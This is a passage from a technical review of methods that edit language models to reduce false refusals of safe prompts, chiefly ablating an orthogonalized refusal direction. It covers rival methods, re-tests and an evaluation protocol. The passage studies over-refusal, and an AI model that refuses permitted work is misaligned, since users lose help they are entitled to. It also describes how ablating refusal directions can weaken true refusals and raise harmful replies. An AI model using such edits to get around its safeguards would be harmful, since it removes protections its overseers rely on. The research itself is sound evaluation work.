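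A test that compared only the overall rates would need about 1,500 harmful prompts to detect a rise in compliance from 3% to 5%. About 400 might be enough if the test compared the original and edited models prompt by prompt and almost no prompts changed from compliance to refusal. Both estimates assume an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

### Conflicting results for Llama 2 7B

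Wang and colleagues report the edited Llama 2 7B's result on the hard XSTest subset as 42.4% in their main table and text, but as 57.6% in the table comparing raw and corrected directions. Both tables give the same starting value, 13.6%, and the same OR-Bench-Hard result, which suggests that they describe the same edit.

The two numbers add up to exactly 100%. With 66 prompts, they correspond to 28 and 38 prompts. One of the tables may give the refusal rate in place of the compliance rate by mistake.

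The results on the full XSTest weakly favor 57.6% over 42.4% as the edited model's compliance rate on the hard subset. The model complied with 85.2% of the 250 safe prompts, so it refused 37. A rate of 42.4% on the hard subset would mean 38 refusals there, more than in the entire set. A rate of 57.6% would mean 28 refusals in the subset and nine elsewhere, which is possible. The evidence is weak because human readers helped to score the full set, and a different verdict on a single reply would remove the contradiction.

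If 57.6% is correct, the gain on this subset was 44 points instead of 29, and the method generalized better to XSTest in this model than the main table suggests. The average gain across the five models would then be about 15 points instead of 12, which is still well below the gain on OR-Bench-Hard.

### General ability

Wang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, ARC-C and perplexity on text from Wikipedia. Lower perplexity is better.

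| Model | MMLU | ARC-C | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52.9 → 52.1 | 47.9 → 47.6 | 38.4 → 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.9 → 66.7 | 53.9 → 52.8 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6 → 47.2 | 44.9 → 44.8 | 11.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.6 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 46.4 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.8 → 63.4 | 53.7 → 53.5 | 6.9 → 6.9 |

They write that every change was smaller than 1.0, but Llama 3 8B's ARC-C score fell by 1.1 points. The mistake matters little in practice, since 1.1 points is about 13 of ARC-C's roughly 1,200 test questions. More interestingly, all ten accuracy scores fell, so the edit probably does reduce ability, though very slightly.

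Ablation reduces performance much less than a safety prompt does. Adding Meta's default prompt for Llama 2 reduced ARC-C scores by more than 5 points in four of the five models, and by 8.4 points in Llama 2 70B.

Multiple-choice and perplexity tests don't require the model to write a reply to a user, so they would not reveal whether an edited model misreads questions or guesses when it should ask for missing information.

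### Finding prompts that recent models refuse

Some models now comply with nearly all the safe prompts in the standard tests, so these tests cannot show much improvement after an edit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested five models on a sample of XSTest's safe prompts in *ORFuzz* and found no false refusals in three of them.

Zhou and colleagues address this by tailoring tests to each model. They start with a prompt that the model refuses and delete parts of it until they find the shortest phrase that still causes a refusal. Another model then writes new, harmless prompts around such phrases, and several models check that these prompts are safe. In one example, "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes" became part of a question about deceiving the audience at a magic show. The method produces about 1,000 prompts per model and needs no access to the model's internals.

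Tests of this kind should supplement fixed ones. If researchers keep only prompts that the original model refuses, its compliance rate starts at zero and the edited model cannot score lower. The results would show which refusals the edit fixes but not any new ones it causes. Language models also choose the labels, so people should check a sample of them.

### A test protocol

The following procedure would avoid most of the problems above. It is for someone who has already extracted a direction and wants to know whether the edited model is good enough to use.

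1. Set the limits before looking at any results. Decide the highest acceptable compliance with harmful prompts, the largest acceptable loss of ability and the smallest gain on safe prompts that would make the edit worthwhile.

2. Keep the final test prompts separate from those used to extract the direction, select a candidate or choose λ. Use whole sources that played no part in those steps, and search for duplicates, since test sets sometimes borrow prompts from one another. If OR-Bench-Hard supplied the direction, report its results separately from the rest.

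3. Collect safe prompts from at least three sources. All 250 safe prompts from XSTest are a good start, along with a random sample of the full OR-Bench collection and some real requests from the intended users. One source is not enough: Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's safe prompts but only 1.6% of XSTest's.

4. Have several people label the safe prompts without seeing any replies. Ask whether a model could answer helpfully without causing harm, and report results with and without the prompts on which they disagree.

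5. Collect at least 400 harmful prompts, and preferably more than 1,000. Include XSTest's unsafe prompts, mildly worded requests and categories of harm that did not contribute to *v*.

6. Add adversarial harmful prompts from an established public collection, and report them separately from plain ones, since an edit can weaken a model against them while leaving plain refusals intact. Keep at least one type of attack out of all earlier tuning, and restrict access to any harmful replies.

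7. Run the original and edited models on the same prompts with the same settings. Use the system prompt that the final product will have, because it can change refusal rates more than the edit does. Sampling temperature seems to matter less. Cui and colleagues found that raising it from 0 to 1 changed Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard by only about 2 points.

8. Score complete replies with two different automatic methods. People should then read every reply on which the methods disagree, every apparent case of harmful compliance and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. For safe prompts, they should separate useful answers from poor answers, partial refusals and full refusals. For harmful prompts, they should separate refusals and harmless replies from replies that give real help.

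9. Count the prompts that changed in each direction, and give confidence intervals for the difference. For XSTest, also count the pairs in which the model answers the safe prompt and refuses its harmful counterpart. Blanket compliance and blanket refusal both score zero on this measure.

10. Break the results down by type of prompt. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of XSTest's safe prompts in Röttger and colleagues' test, but it refused 52% of those about the private details of fictional characters.

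11. Test ability with written tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. Include requests that are impossible or lack necessary information, and check that the edited model still says so.

12. Run the final test once. If the model fails and the researchers change λ or choose another direction, they need new test prompts for the next attempt, because the old ones have become part of the tuning.

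## Whether false refusal has a single direction

Wang and colleagues delete a single direction, so their method can fix most false refusals only if most of them depend on it. Their edit helped much more on OR-Bench-Hard, which was used to find the direction, than on XSTest or OKTest, which is some reason to doubt that most do. Maskey and colleagues argue that false refusals have different directions for different tasks rather than a common one.

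### Directions that vary by task

In the routine-task experiments described earlier, one prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B for the sentiment of the question "How to kill a person?" Labeling that question as negative would not help anyone kill, so Maskey and colleagues count a refusal here as a false refusal.

Activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by task. Falsely refused translation prompts lay among the other translation prompts, not near the harmful prompts that the model had refused. The researchers measured this grouping with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping prompts by task gave a score of 0.45 at layer 12. Within each task, grouping prompts by whether the model refused them gave a score of at most 0.17.

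These scores don't show that the tasks have different refusal directions. Suppose translation prompts average (0, 0), sentiment prompts average (10, 0), and refusal moves any prompt by (0, 1). Refused prompts would stay close to their task's group, even though the refusal direction is the same for both tasks.

Comparing the directions themselves gives better evidence. For each task, Maskey and colleagues subtracted the average activation on answered prompts from the average on falsely refused ones, and the resulting directions differed between tasks. However, their original dataset had only 48 false refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, and averages over so few prompts are noisy. Joad and colleagues got somewhat different false-refusal directions even from separate samples of the same data, so we should expect the estimates for two tasks to differ somewhat even if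 the tasks share a direction.

An extended dataset has 3,725 prompts across 12 tasks. The task affects how often the model refuses. It falsely refused 37% of benign translation prompts, 28% of those asking for sentiment and 24% of those asking for keywords, but under 2% of those asking it to label parts of speech or shuffle words.

With this dataset, Maskey and colleagues also measured how much of the tasks' directions the best single direction could capture in three models.

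| Model | False-refusal directions | True-refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

False refusals vary more by task than true refusals do in all three models, but the gap is large only in Llama. Maskey and colleagues accept that their claim about false refusals is weaker for the other two. Noise may also account for part of Llama's gap. Of the six tasks with enough false refusals to analyze, five had only 11 to 18 each, while four of the six had at least 56 true refusals each.

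Even by Maskey and colleagues' own percentages, ablating a single direction should only partly fix false refusal. If *d* is a task's direction and *u* is the single direction, both of length 1, then ablating *u* removes a share (u·d)² of *d*'s component along itself. If the tasks' directions have equal lengths, the average of this share across tasks is the percentage in the table. Ablating *u* would therefore remove, on average, about 47% of a task's false-refusal component in Llama and 75% in Qwen. Removing half might be enough for a prompt just past the point at which the model refuses, but not for one far beyond it.

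They also argue that false refusals occupy more dimensions than true ones, because it takes more principal components (directions chosen to capture as much variation as possible) to explain 80% of the variance in activations on falsely refused prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts concern different subjects, so their activations would vary in many dimensions even if every refusal shifted them by the same vector. The table more directly measures the relevant variation, which is in the shift from answering to refusing.

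### Correcting each task separately

Maskey and colleagues tested two ways of reducing false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. One ablates the global true-refusal direction. The other, SafeConstellations, which they had published in 2025, corrects each task separately.

SafeConstellations starts from examples of each task that the model answered and examples that it refused. Their average activations at successive layers give each task a typical path toward an answer and a typical path toward a refusal. For a new prompt, the method identifies the task and moves the activations toward that task's path to an answer. In simplified form, the change at one layer is

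x′ = x + α(average on answered prompts − average on refused prompts)

where both averages come from the same task and α sets the strength. The method applies this only to tasks that the developer has designated as benign.

| Method | False refusals | True refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the true-refusal direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| SafeConstellations | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

Ablation removed 30 points of false refusal and 45 points of true refusal, so it did more harm than good. SafeConstellations did better, removing 55 points of false refusal and 35 points of true refusal, but the model still lost more than half of its true refusals, which would be unacceptable in most products. One possible reason is that harmful requests can occur within the same tasks as benign ones and receive the same push toward an answer.

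Maskey and colleagues conclude that ablating a global direction cannot properly fix false refusals. Their experiment supports this only for the direction they ablated, the true-refusal direction *v*. Wang and colleagues ablate *w*′ to avoid deleting *v*, so the poor result from deleting *v* is a reason to orthogonalize and doesn't show that orthogonalization fails.

The false refusals also differ in kind. In the question about killing a Python process, "killing" has a harmless meaning, which the model has to recognize to answer correctly. In the request to judge the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", "kill" has its usual meaning but the task is harmless, so the model has to distinguish processing a text from acting on it. These two kinds of mistake could easily have different directions, even if the direction is fairly consistent within each kind.

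SafeConstellations would be hard to apply to the Python question, because a general question does not belong to a repeated task with its own stored examples. It seems better suited to a product that repeatedly performs the same few tasks, such as a translation service.

### How much the two directions overlap

Wang et al. found that ablating *w* damaged true refusals, and inferred that the true-refusal and false-refusal directions overlap. Maskey et al. and Joad et al. measured the overlap directly, and their results vary widely. The last column shows how much of the false-refusal direction's length would remain after orthogonalization.

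| Model | Source of the false refusals | Similarity to a true-refusal direction | Length remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation and sentiment tasks | 0.41 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Extended set of tasks | 0.67 | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Extended set of tasks | 0.90 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Large mixed collection | 0.10 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | XSTest | 0.53 | 85% |

The first three rows come from Maskey and colleagues. Their similarity of 0.41 is based on the 48 original false refusals, and the larger dataset suggests substantially more overlap in the same model. Gemma 3's directions are close to parallel, so orthogonalization would discard over half of the false-refusal direction's length, and sampling errors would have a larger effect on what remained.

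The last two rows come from Joad and colleagues, who compared safe prompts that the model refused with safe prompts that it answered. Their direction should therefore reflect less of the alarming wording that *w* and *v* probably share, which may partly explain the low figure of 0.10.

The XSTest result fits less well with the idea of a single false-refusal direction. The direction from XSTest's false refusals had a similarity of 0.53 to the main collection's true-refusal directions, but only 0.15 to its false-refusal directions. Orthogonalization may therefore remove much of what XSTest's false refusals share with other refusals.

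Noise from the small XSTest sample can't fully explain why the XSTest direction has low similarity to the other false-refusal directions. Random noise in a direction reduces its similarity to every other direction by about the same factor. Since the XSTest direction's similarity to the true-refusal direction still reached 0.53, noise cannot have reduced its similarities by much more than half. Without noise, its similarity to the other false-refusal directions would probably be no higher than about 0.3.

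Ablation results are less discouraging for the idea of a single direction. Ablating the direction that Wang and colleagues extracted from OR-Bench-Hard raised Llama 2 7B's compliance on the hard XSTest subset by at least 29 points. Using the same kind of pseudo-harmful and everyday prompts may capture something common to both sources that Joad and colleagues' contrast leaves out, or Llama 2 may have a more uniform false-refusal direction than Gemma 2.

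### One control for every refusal

Another objection is that the same mechanism may control all refusals, in which case no edit could reduce false refusals alone. Joad and colleagues added the direction for each of their 11 categories of refusal, one at a time, to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. At the lowest strength they report, 10, the model refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of benign ones. At strength 100, it refused at least 98% of harmful prompts and at least 88% of benign ones, whichever direction they added.

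Quite different directions could produce almost the same balance between refusals of harmful and benign prompts. Adding the direction for help with crimes at strength 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person at strength 60 gave rates of 100% and 66%, although the two directions have a similarity of only 0.41. The refusals differed mainly in the reasons the model gave. With the second direction, it almost always said that it was an AI and could not do such things, while with the safety directions it mostly cited harm or ethics.

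This is in tension with Wang and colleagues' results. If true and false refusals shared one control, turning it down should reduce both. Yet their edit made Llama 2 7B answer far more of the benign prompts in OR-Bench-Hard but only a few more harmful prompts.

Part of the explanation may be that adding a direction tests whether it can cause refusals, whereas ablating it tests whether the refusals of particular prompts depend on it. Joad and colleagues found much larger differences between directions when they ablated them. In Gemma, ablating the direction from any single category stopped at most 14% of refusals, but some directions from mixtures of categories stopped most of them. Mixtures of the same design also gave different results. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the directions from five random samples stopped between 17% and 64% of refusals.

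Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction reduced false refusals to nearly zero. However, Gemma had already answered the benign prompts in this test before the edit, so the result shows only that the edit did not create new false refusals in Gemma. The drop from 55% to 25% that Maskey and colleagues report is better evidence that ablating a true-refusal direction also reduces false refusals.

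None of the 11 directions is equivalent to *w*, and none is orthogonalized against a true-refusal direction. The one labeled as over-refusal contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, so it is closer to a true-refusal direction. Its similarity to the general safety direction is 0.63.

The direction for incomplete requests happens to be nearly orthogonal to the general safety direction, with a similarity of 0.13, so adding it at strength 100 moves activations only 13 units along the safety direction. This still led the model to refuse 88% of benign prompts, mostly by saying that it did not understand the request. The 13 units of overlap could not explain such a high rate, because adding the safety direction itself led the model to refuse only 25% of benign prompts at strength 10 and 59% at strength 30.

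A direction can therefore cause refusals with little contribution from the safety direction. Some false refusals might depend on such a direction, and ablating it could then leave true refusals largely intact.

### How orthogonalization could be selective

Orthogonalization might work even if true and false refusals share one refusal signal. Suppose an activation has three features: the shared refusal signal, harmfulness and alarming wording. An average harmless prompt is at (0, 0, 0), a harmful one at (1, 1, 1) and a falsely refused one at (1, 0, 1). Then v = (1, 1, 1), w = (1, 0, 1), and subtracting w's projection onto v from w gives w′ = (0.33, −0.67, 0.33).

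The next table adds a borderline prompt that is only half as harmful as the harmful one.

| Prompt | Before ablating *w*′ | After ablating *w*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely refused | (1, 0, 1) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) |
| Borderline | (1, 0.5, 1) | (0.83, 0.83, 0.83) |
| Harmful | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Ablating *w*′ reduces the refusal signal by a third on the falsely refused prompt and leaves it unchanged on the harmful one, although the signal was equally strong in both before. This happens because *w*′ combines refusal and alarming wording with an absence of harmfulness, and the harmful prompt has no component along that combination. In effect, the edit makes the strength of the refusal signal depend more on harmfulness.

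This could reconcile Joad and colleagues' single control with Wang and colleagues' selective edit. Adding a refusal direction raises the shared signal on every prompt, while ablating *w*′ lowers it by an amount that depends on the prompt's other features. But ablating *w*′ also raises the falsely refused prompt's harmfulness component from 0 to 0.67. Later layers could undo some of the benefit if they convert harmfulness into refusal. Researchers could check this by measuring both components after every layer.

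### Whether the model judges the prompt harmful

The three-feature example requires the model to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that falsely refused prompts resembled harmless ones at the end of the user's text and refused ones at the end of the template. They conclude that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. On this account, the error in many false refusals occurs between representing the request's harmfulness and producing a reply.

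Their follow-up test supports this only in part. It asked the model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to reverse the answer and adding the refusal direction generally did not, so the two have different effects. But the unreversed answer was "No", which a model might also say to refuse. Adding the refusal direction could therefore favor "No" whether or not the model's judgment of harm had changed. When a reader of their LessWrong post raised a similar concern, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words that express refusal. They expected mixed results if the model could answer freely, with the model sometimes declining to answer.

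If falsely refused prompts do look harmless at the end of the user's text, a system could ablate *w*′ only when a detector classifies the prompt as harmless. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which uses the model's own representation of harmfulness, and they report that it is particularly good at recognizing falsely refused prompts. Selective ablation would give true refusals some protection that does not depend on orthogonalization, although a harmful prompt that the detector misclassified would lose it.

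The finding may not extend to Maskey and colleagues' tasks. When a user asks for the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", the quoted text does ask about killing, so the model may represent the prompt as harmful even though the task is safe. The Python question may instead look harmless to the model at first and trigger refusal later. If so, the two kinds of false refusal arise at different steps, and ablating a direction to fix one may do little for the other. A simple test would be to measure how strongly the model represents both kinds of prompt as harmful at the end of the user's text.

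### How many dimensions refusal needs

If one direction is not enough, researchers could ablate several. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the ablation method, propose a way to count how many directions are needed to control a behavior. They add or ablate *k* directions and measure how often the behavior changes as intended while the replies remain coherent. The behavior's *steering dimensionality* is the value of *k* at which control levels off.

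In tests of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to induce or suppress most refusals of harmful requests, and adding more had little further effect. Directions calculated in different ways gave comparable control, so "one-dimensional" here means that one direction is sufficient, not that only one direction works.

When models were instructed to refuse every request, ablating the directions for refusing harmful requests barely affected their refusals. Directions calculated specifically for this kind of refusal didn't control it reliably either, even when the researchers used five. Ablating them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it reduced refusals but also made the replies less coherent.

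The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers calculated the two sets of directions differently. They compared prompts for harmful requests but completed replies for the general kind, measuring the activations at the last token of each reply. The model had finished refusing by then, so these directions may have reflected the content of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. But this would not explain why the directions from harmful prompts failed on the instructed refusals, so the two kinds of refusal probably do differ.

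They did not test false refusals. Safety training produces both true and false refusals, so one direction might also be enough to suppress the false ones. But a steering dimensionality of one would not show that the edit is safe, because the direction that suppresses false refusals might also suppress true ones. Researchers would need to count the directions that fix false refusals after the overlap with *v* is removed.

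A matched dataset could help separate real differences between kinds of refusal from differences between their prompts. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 groups of four prompts with the same topic and format. In each group, one prompt is unanswerable, one is unsafe, and the other two are slightly edited versions of these that the model should answer.

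In six models, the directions for refusing unanswerable and unsafe prompts had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. These are generally higher than the typical 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between categories. Choosing the most similar layer raises these figures, and the categories differ, but matching the prompts probably also contributes to the higher similarity.

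Joad and colleagues' data also suggest that the source of the prompts matters. They used CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. The direction for its harmful requests has a similarity of 0.66 to the direction for harmful requests from another collection, and a slightly higher similarity of 0.72 to the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate questions, which have no settled answer. Source is not the only influence, since the direction for harmful CoCoNot requests is even closer to the directions for several safety categories from a third collection. But researchers comparing false refusals from different datasets could easily mistake differences in writing style for differences in the cause of refusal.

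### An experiment to decide between the accounts

The most informative experiment would test whether an orthogonalized direction from one kind of false refusal also fixes other kinds. Researchers could collect at least three kinds of prompts: questions that use an alarming word in a harmless sense, safe questions about sensitive subjects, and ordinary tasks involving alarming texts. For each kind, they would match falsely refused prompts with similar ones that the model answers, then calculate *w* and orthogonalize it against *v*.

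They would next ablate each *w*′ in turn and measure false refusals of every kind, along with true refusals. The accounts predict different results.

| Account | Effect on the same kind of false refusal | Effect on other kinds | Effect on true refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared false-refusal direction | Large reduction | Similar reduction | Little change |
| A separate direction for each kind or task | Large reduction | Much smaller reduction | Little change |
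| One control for all refusals | Any reduction depends on the shared control | Similar reduction | Falls along with false refusals |

The researchers should protect *v* at every layer and repeat the calculation with several random samples of each kind. If two samples of the same kind give directions with very different effects, a difference between kinds would be weak evidence that the kinds have separate directions.

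A second stage would pool the falsely refused prompts, remove the overlap with *v* and ablate the best one, two, three or five remaining directions. If one direction worked as well as five on new prompts, Wang and colleagues' use of a single vector would be justified. If adding directions kept improving the results, a larger set would be worth considering, but only if the model still refused harmful prompts and its ordinary replies did not get worse.

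Dabas and colleagues ran a test that resembles part of the first stage. The *w* from OR-Bench worked far better than the one from OKTest, which favors separate directions over one shared direction. But OKTest probably supplied too few refused prompts to estimate *w* well. The averages also combine several test sets, so they don't show whether each direction worked best on its own source.

Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for the experiment because Maskey and colleagues found the strongest evidence of task-specific directions in it. Llama 2 7B would be a useful second choice because Wang and colleagues' edit fixed the most false refusals in that model. Adding a Gemma model would show whether the method still works when *w* and *v* are nearly parallel.

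## Re-tests and other remedies compared

Wang and colleagues compared their edit with several other remedies on Llama 2 7B, using all of XSTest. The edited model answered 85.2% of the safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. With SCANS, a method that steers each prompt toward or away from refusal, the model answered 91.8% of the safe prompts and 6.5% of the unsafe ones. With Self-CD, which compares the model's predictions with and without a safety prompt, it answered 85.2% and 2.5%. SCANS therefore answered about 16 more of the 250 safe prompts than the edit did, but also 13 more of the 200 unsafe ones.

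However, Wang and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other figures from the SCANS paper, so the two groups may have scored replies differently. Since 91.8% of 250 prompts is not a whole number, the SCANS researchers probably averaged several ratings or used a different number of prompts.

The comparison of general ability is even weaker. Wang and colleagues list an MMLU score of 40.5 for SCANS and 47.2 for their edit, and conclude that SCANS reduces ability. But they give no score for the unsteered model under the SCANS researchers' set-up. MMLU scores depend on details such as the number of worked examples in the prompt, so without that baseline, 40.5 could reflect a large loss or none.

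### How the main rivals work

SCANS first classifies the prompt as harmful or safe. It then adds a refusal vector to the activations in the middle layers if the prompt seems harmful, and subtracts the vector if the prompt seems safe. The classification takes extra time and memory for every prompt. If SCANS misclassifies a harmful prompt as safe, it steers the model toward answering it.

Self-CD, which Shi and colleagues introduced along with OKTest, changes how each token is chosen and leaves the activations unchanged. It runs the model twice on the same request, once with a system prompt that stresses safety and once without, and lowers the scores of tokens that the safety prompt made more likely. For example, suppose the safety prompt raises the score of "I" from 4 to 5 and lowers the score of "Sure" from 3.5 to 3. In a simplified calculation, subtracting each change from the score without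 the safety prompt gives 4 − 1 = 3 for "I" and 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 for "Sure", so the reply begins with "Sure" instead of "I". Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation.

ACTOR, a method from Dabas and colleagues, fine-tunes a single layer. It calculates a difference-in-means refusal vector from 64 harmful and 64 benign prompts, then trains the layer to produce activations with less of that vector on safe and pseudo-harmful prompts and more of it on harmful ones. It recalculates the vector during training. ACTOR requires prompts labeled by type but no model answers, and the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

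GOAL, from Chen and colleagues, fine-tunes roughly the middle third of the layers on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 pseudo-harmful prompts, each paired with a suitable answer. It uses the gradient subtraction described earlier, which removes the ten main directions of the harmful examples' updates from each pseudo-harmful example's update. The training also pushes the final-layer activations for harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts apart.

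GOAL's benefit depends on which directions it subtracts. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B without the second part and measured compliance on OR-Bench-Hard. Compliance was 66.0% with plain fine-tuning, 72.0% with the ten harmful directions subtracted, 59.7% with ten random directions subtracted, and 51.2% with ten directions from ordinary examples subtracted. So the benefit comes from protecting true refusals specifically, which is also the reason for orthogonalizing *w* against *v*.

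### The edit in other researchers' hands

Later papers call the ablation method "Surgical", after the title of the paper that introduced it. Two teams re-tested the method in its original form on Llama 2 7B. Dabas and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge replies, and Chen and colleagues, in October 2026, used GPT-5.1. The table shows percent compliance before and after ablation.

| Test | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest |
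|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 14.8 → 65.6 | 59.0 → 65.0 |
| Dabas and colleagues | 29.5 → 69.2 | 76.0 → 89.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 26.5 → 67.9 | 76.0 → 90.3 |

The three results for the edited model on OR-Bench-Hard differ by at most 4 points, so the main finding replicates well. The unedited model scored higher in the re-tests, perhaps because a language-model judge accepts some replies that string matching counts as refusals.

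On OKTest, Wang and colleagues found a gain of 6 points, which is small enough to be chance. The gain was 13 to 14 points in both re-tests, which used the full set of 300 questions. The direction came from OR-Bench-Hard in all three tests, so it seems to affect false refusals on prompts from other sources too.

Results for the other models agree less well with the original test. For Llama 2 13B, Chen and colleagues found that compliance on OR-Bench-Hard rose 40 points, from 20.0% to 60.0%, about twice the original gain of 21 points. For Gemma 7B, they found a rise of 5 points, compared with 13 originally. They used the method's default settings, so the differences probably come from the judge, the sample of prompts or the direction that the procedure selected.

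### Safety losses

The original tests on harmful prompts were too small to show whether the edit weakens true refusals. Chen and colleagues used 616 harmful prompts, the 100 from JailbreakBench and 516 from four other collections.

On the 516 prompts, the unedited Llama 2 7B gave one harmful reply and the edited model gave 12. Either 11 replies became harmful and none became safe, or 12 became harmful and one became safe. In both cases, a change at least this one-sided would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time, so the increase in harmful replies is almost certainly real, although it amounts to only 2% of the prompts.

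Gemma 7B lost more safety. Its harmful replies on the same prompts rose from 13 to 31, and its refusals of AdvBench prompts fell from 94.0% to 91.0% in the test by Dabas and colleagues. In the original test, Gemma had been slightly safer after the edit. Llama 2 13B's harmful replies rose from one to three, which could easily be chance.

AdvBench is a lenient test for this method because it is one of the three collections used to derive the true-refusal direction. This may be why Dabas and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's AdvBench safety score fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%.

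### Comparison with fine-tuning and SCANS

The next table summarizes Chen and colleagues' comparison. The first number in each cell is the average percentage of safe prompts answered across XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard, OKTest, PHTest (a large set of automatically generated pseudo-harmful prompts) and 379 safe prompts from CoCoNot. The second is the number of harmful replies to the 616 harmful prompts, calculated from the published percentages.

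| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61.9; 5 | 60.0; 5 | 71.7; 23 |
| Ablating *w*′ | 84.0; 17 | 79.0; 8 | 77.5; 44 |
| SCANS | 82.2; 25 | 77.8; 3 | 69.6; 31 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.5; 15 | 84.0; 4 | 76.0; 16 |
| ACTOR | 88.4; 17 | 83.6; 7 | 79.9; 33 |
| GOAL | 90.9; 11 | 89.7; 4 | 85.7; 9 |

With GOAL, all three models did best on safe prompts and also gave few harmful replies. With ACTOR, the share of safe prompts answered was 2 to 5 points higher than with the edit, while the Llama models gave about as many harmful replies and Gemma gave fewer.

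Plain fine-tuning on the same 500 examples matched the edit on Llama 2 7B and beat it by 5 points on the 13B model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the improvement comes from the training data. When they replaced part of the ordinary data in a set of 21,000 safety-training examples with OR-Bench prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 34% to 76%.

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the trained methods had an advantage because their training data included prompts from XSTest, PHTest and OR-Bench-Hard, while the edit's direction came from OR-Bench-Hard alone. OKTest and CoCoNot are fairer tests because no method used them for training. On those two sets, ACTOR still beat the edit by 3 to 4 points in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth.

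SCANS's results varied widely across models and prompts. In Llama 2 7B it gave the best OKTest result of any method, 97.7%, but reached only 40.5% on OR-Bench-Hard. In Gemma it increased false refusals on XSTest, cutting compliance from 69.8% to 56.0%. Dabas and colleagues found nearly the same three results, so the weak scores seem to come from SCANS itself rather than from one team's set-up.

SCANS did not reduce general ability in these tests. Llama 2 7B scored 46.8% on MMLU with and without SCANS, and 46.5% after the false-refusal direction was ablated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that SCANS changed MMLU scores by at most one point in three models. The low score for SCANS in the original comparison probably came from a different test set-up.

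Self-CD did worse. It lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 14 points in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Dabas and colleagues found that it reduced Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on AdvBench prompts from 99.6% to 95.8%, the largest safety loss of any method they tried on that model.

### Who ran the tests

Each of these comparisons comes from a team that developed a competing method, and each team concluded that its own method offered the best balance. A team usually knows its own method better and has more reason to tune it carefully. For example, Chen and colleagues used the edit's default settings, including full orthogonalization, although Wang and colleagues had suggested λ = 0.8 as a good compromise for most of their models. With a lower λ, the edited model would probably have complied with more safe prompts but also given more harmful replies.

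ACTOR's lead over the edit on Llama 2 7B is fairly well established, because Chen and colleagues, who developed neither method, got results close to those of ACTOR's own developers. On the four sets of safe prompts that both teams used, the edited model averaged 84.8% in one test and 85.6% in the other, while ACTOR averaged 89.1% and 90.5%, a lead of 4 to 5 points. GOAL's lead is less certain because only its developers have reported it.

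To check whether the answers were useful, Chen and colleagues had three people read Llama 2 7B's replies to 200 safe prompts without knowing which method had produced them. With GOAL, the model refused 10% of the prompts, but only 76% of its replies were both helpful and correct. The figures were 15% and 70% for ACTOR, and 21.5% and 66.5% for plain fine-tuning. The check did not include the edit, so nobody has compared the usefulness of the edited model's answers with that of the trained models' answers.

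### A recent model

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, released in 2025. It already answered 84.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and at least 93% in each of the other four sets, which left little over-refusal for any method to reduce.

| Method | OR-Bench-Hard | Average of five sets | Safety, 516 prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.4 | 92.7 | 99.6 | 76.8 |
| Ablating *w*′ | 85.8 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 75.9 |
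| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 | 76.8 |
| ACTOR | 86.3 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 75.2 |
| GOAL | 86.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 76.0 |

The edit gained 0.8 points on average but lowered both safety and MMLU accuracy by about a point, which is a poor trade-off for most purposes. Plain fine-tuning gained slightly more with no measurable loss.

A shortage of refused prompts may have limited the edit. At these rates, Qwen3-8B would refuse only about 200 of the roughly 1,300 prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and the procedure needs 160. ACTOR trains on pseudo-harmful prompts that the model does not have to refuse. In Llama 2 7B, ACTOR beat plain fine-tuning with as few as 25 pseudo-harmful prompts.

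### The equal-shift objection

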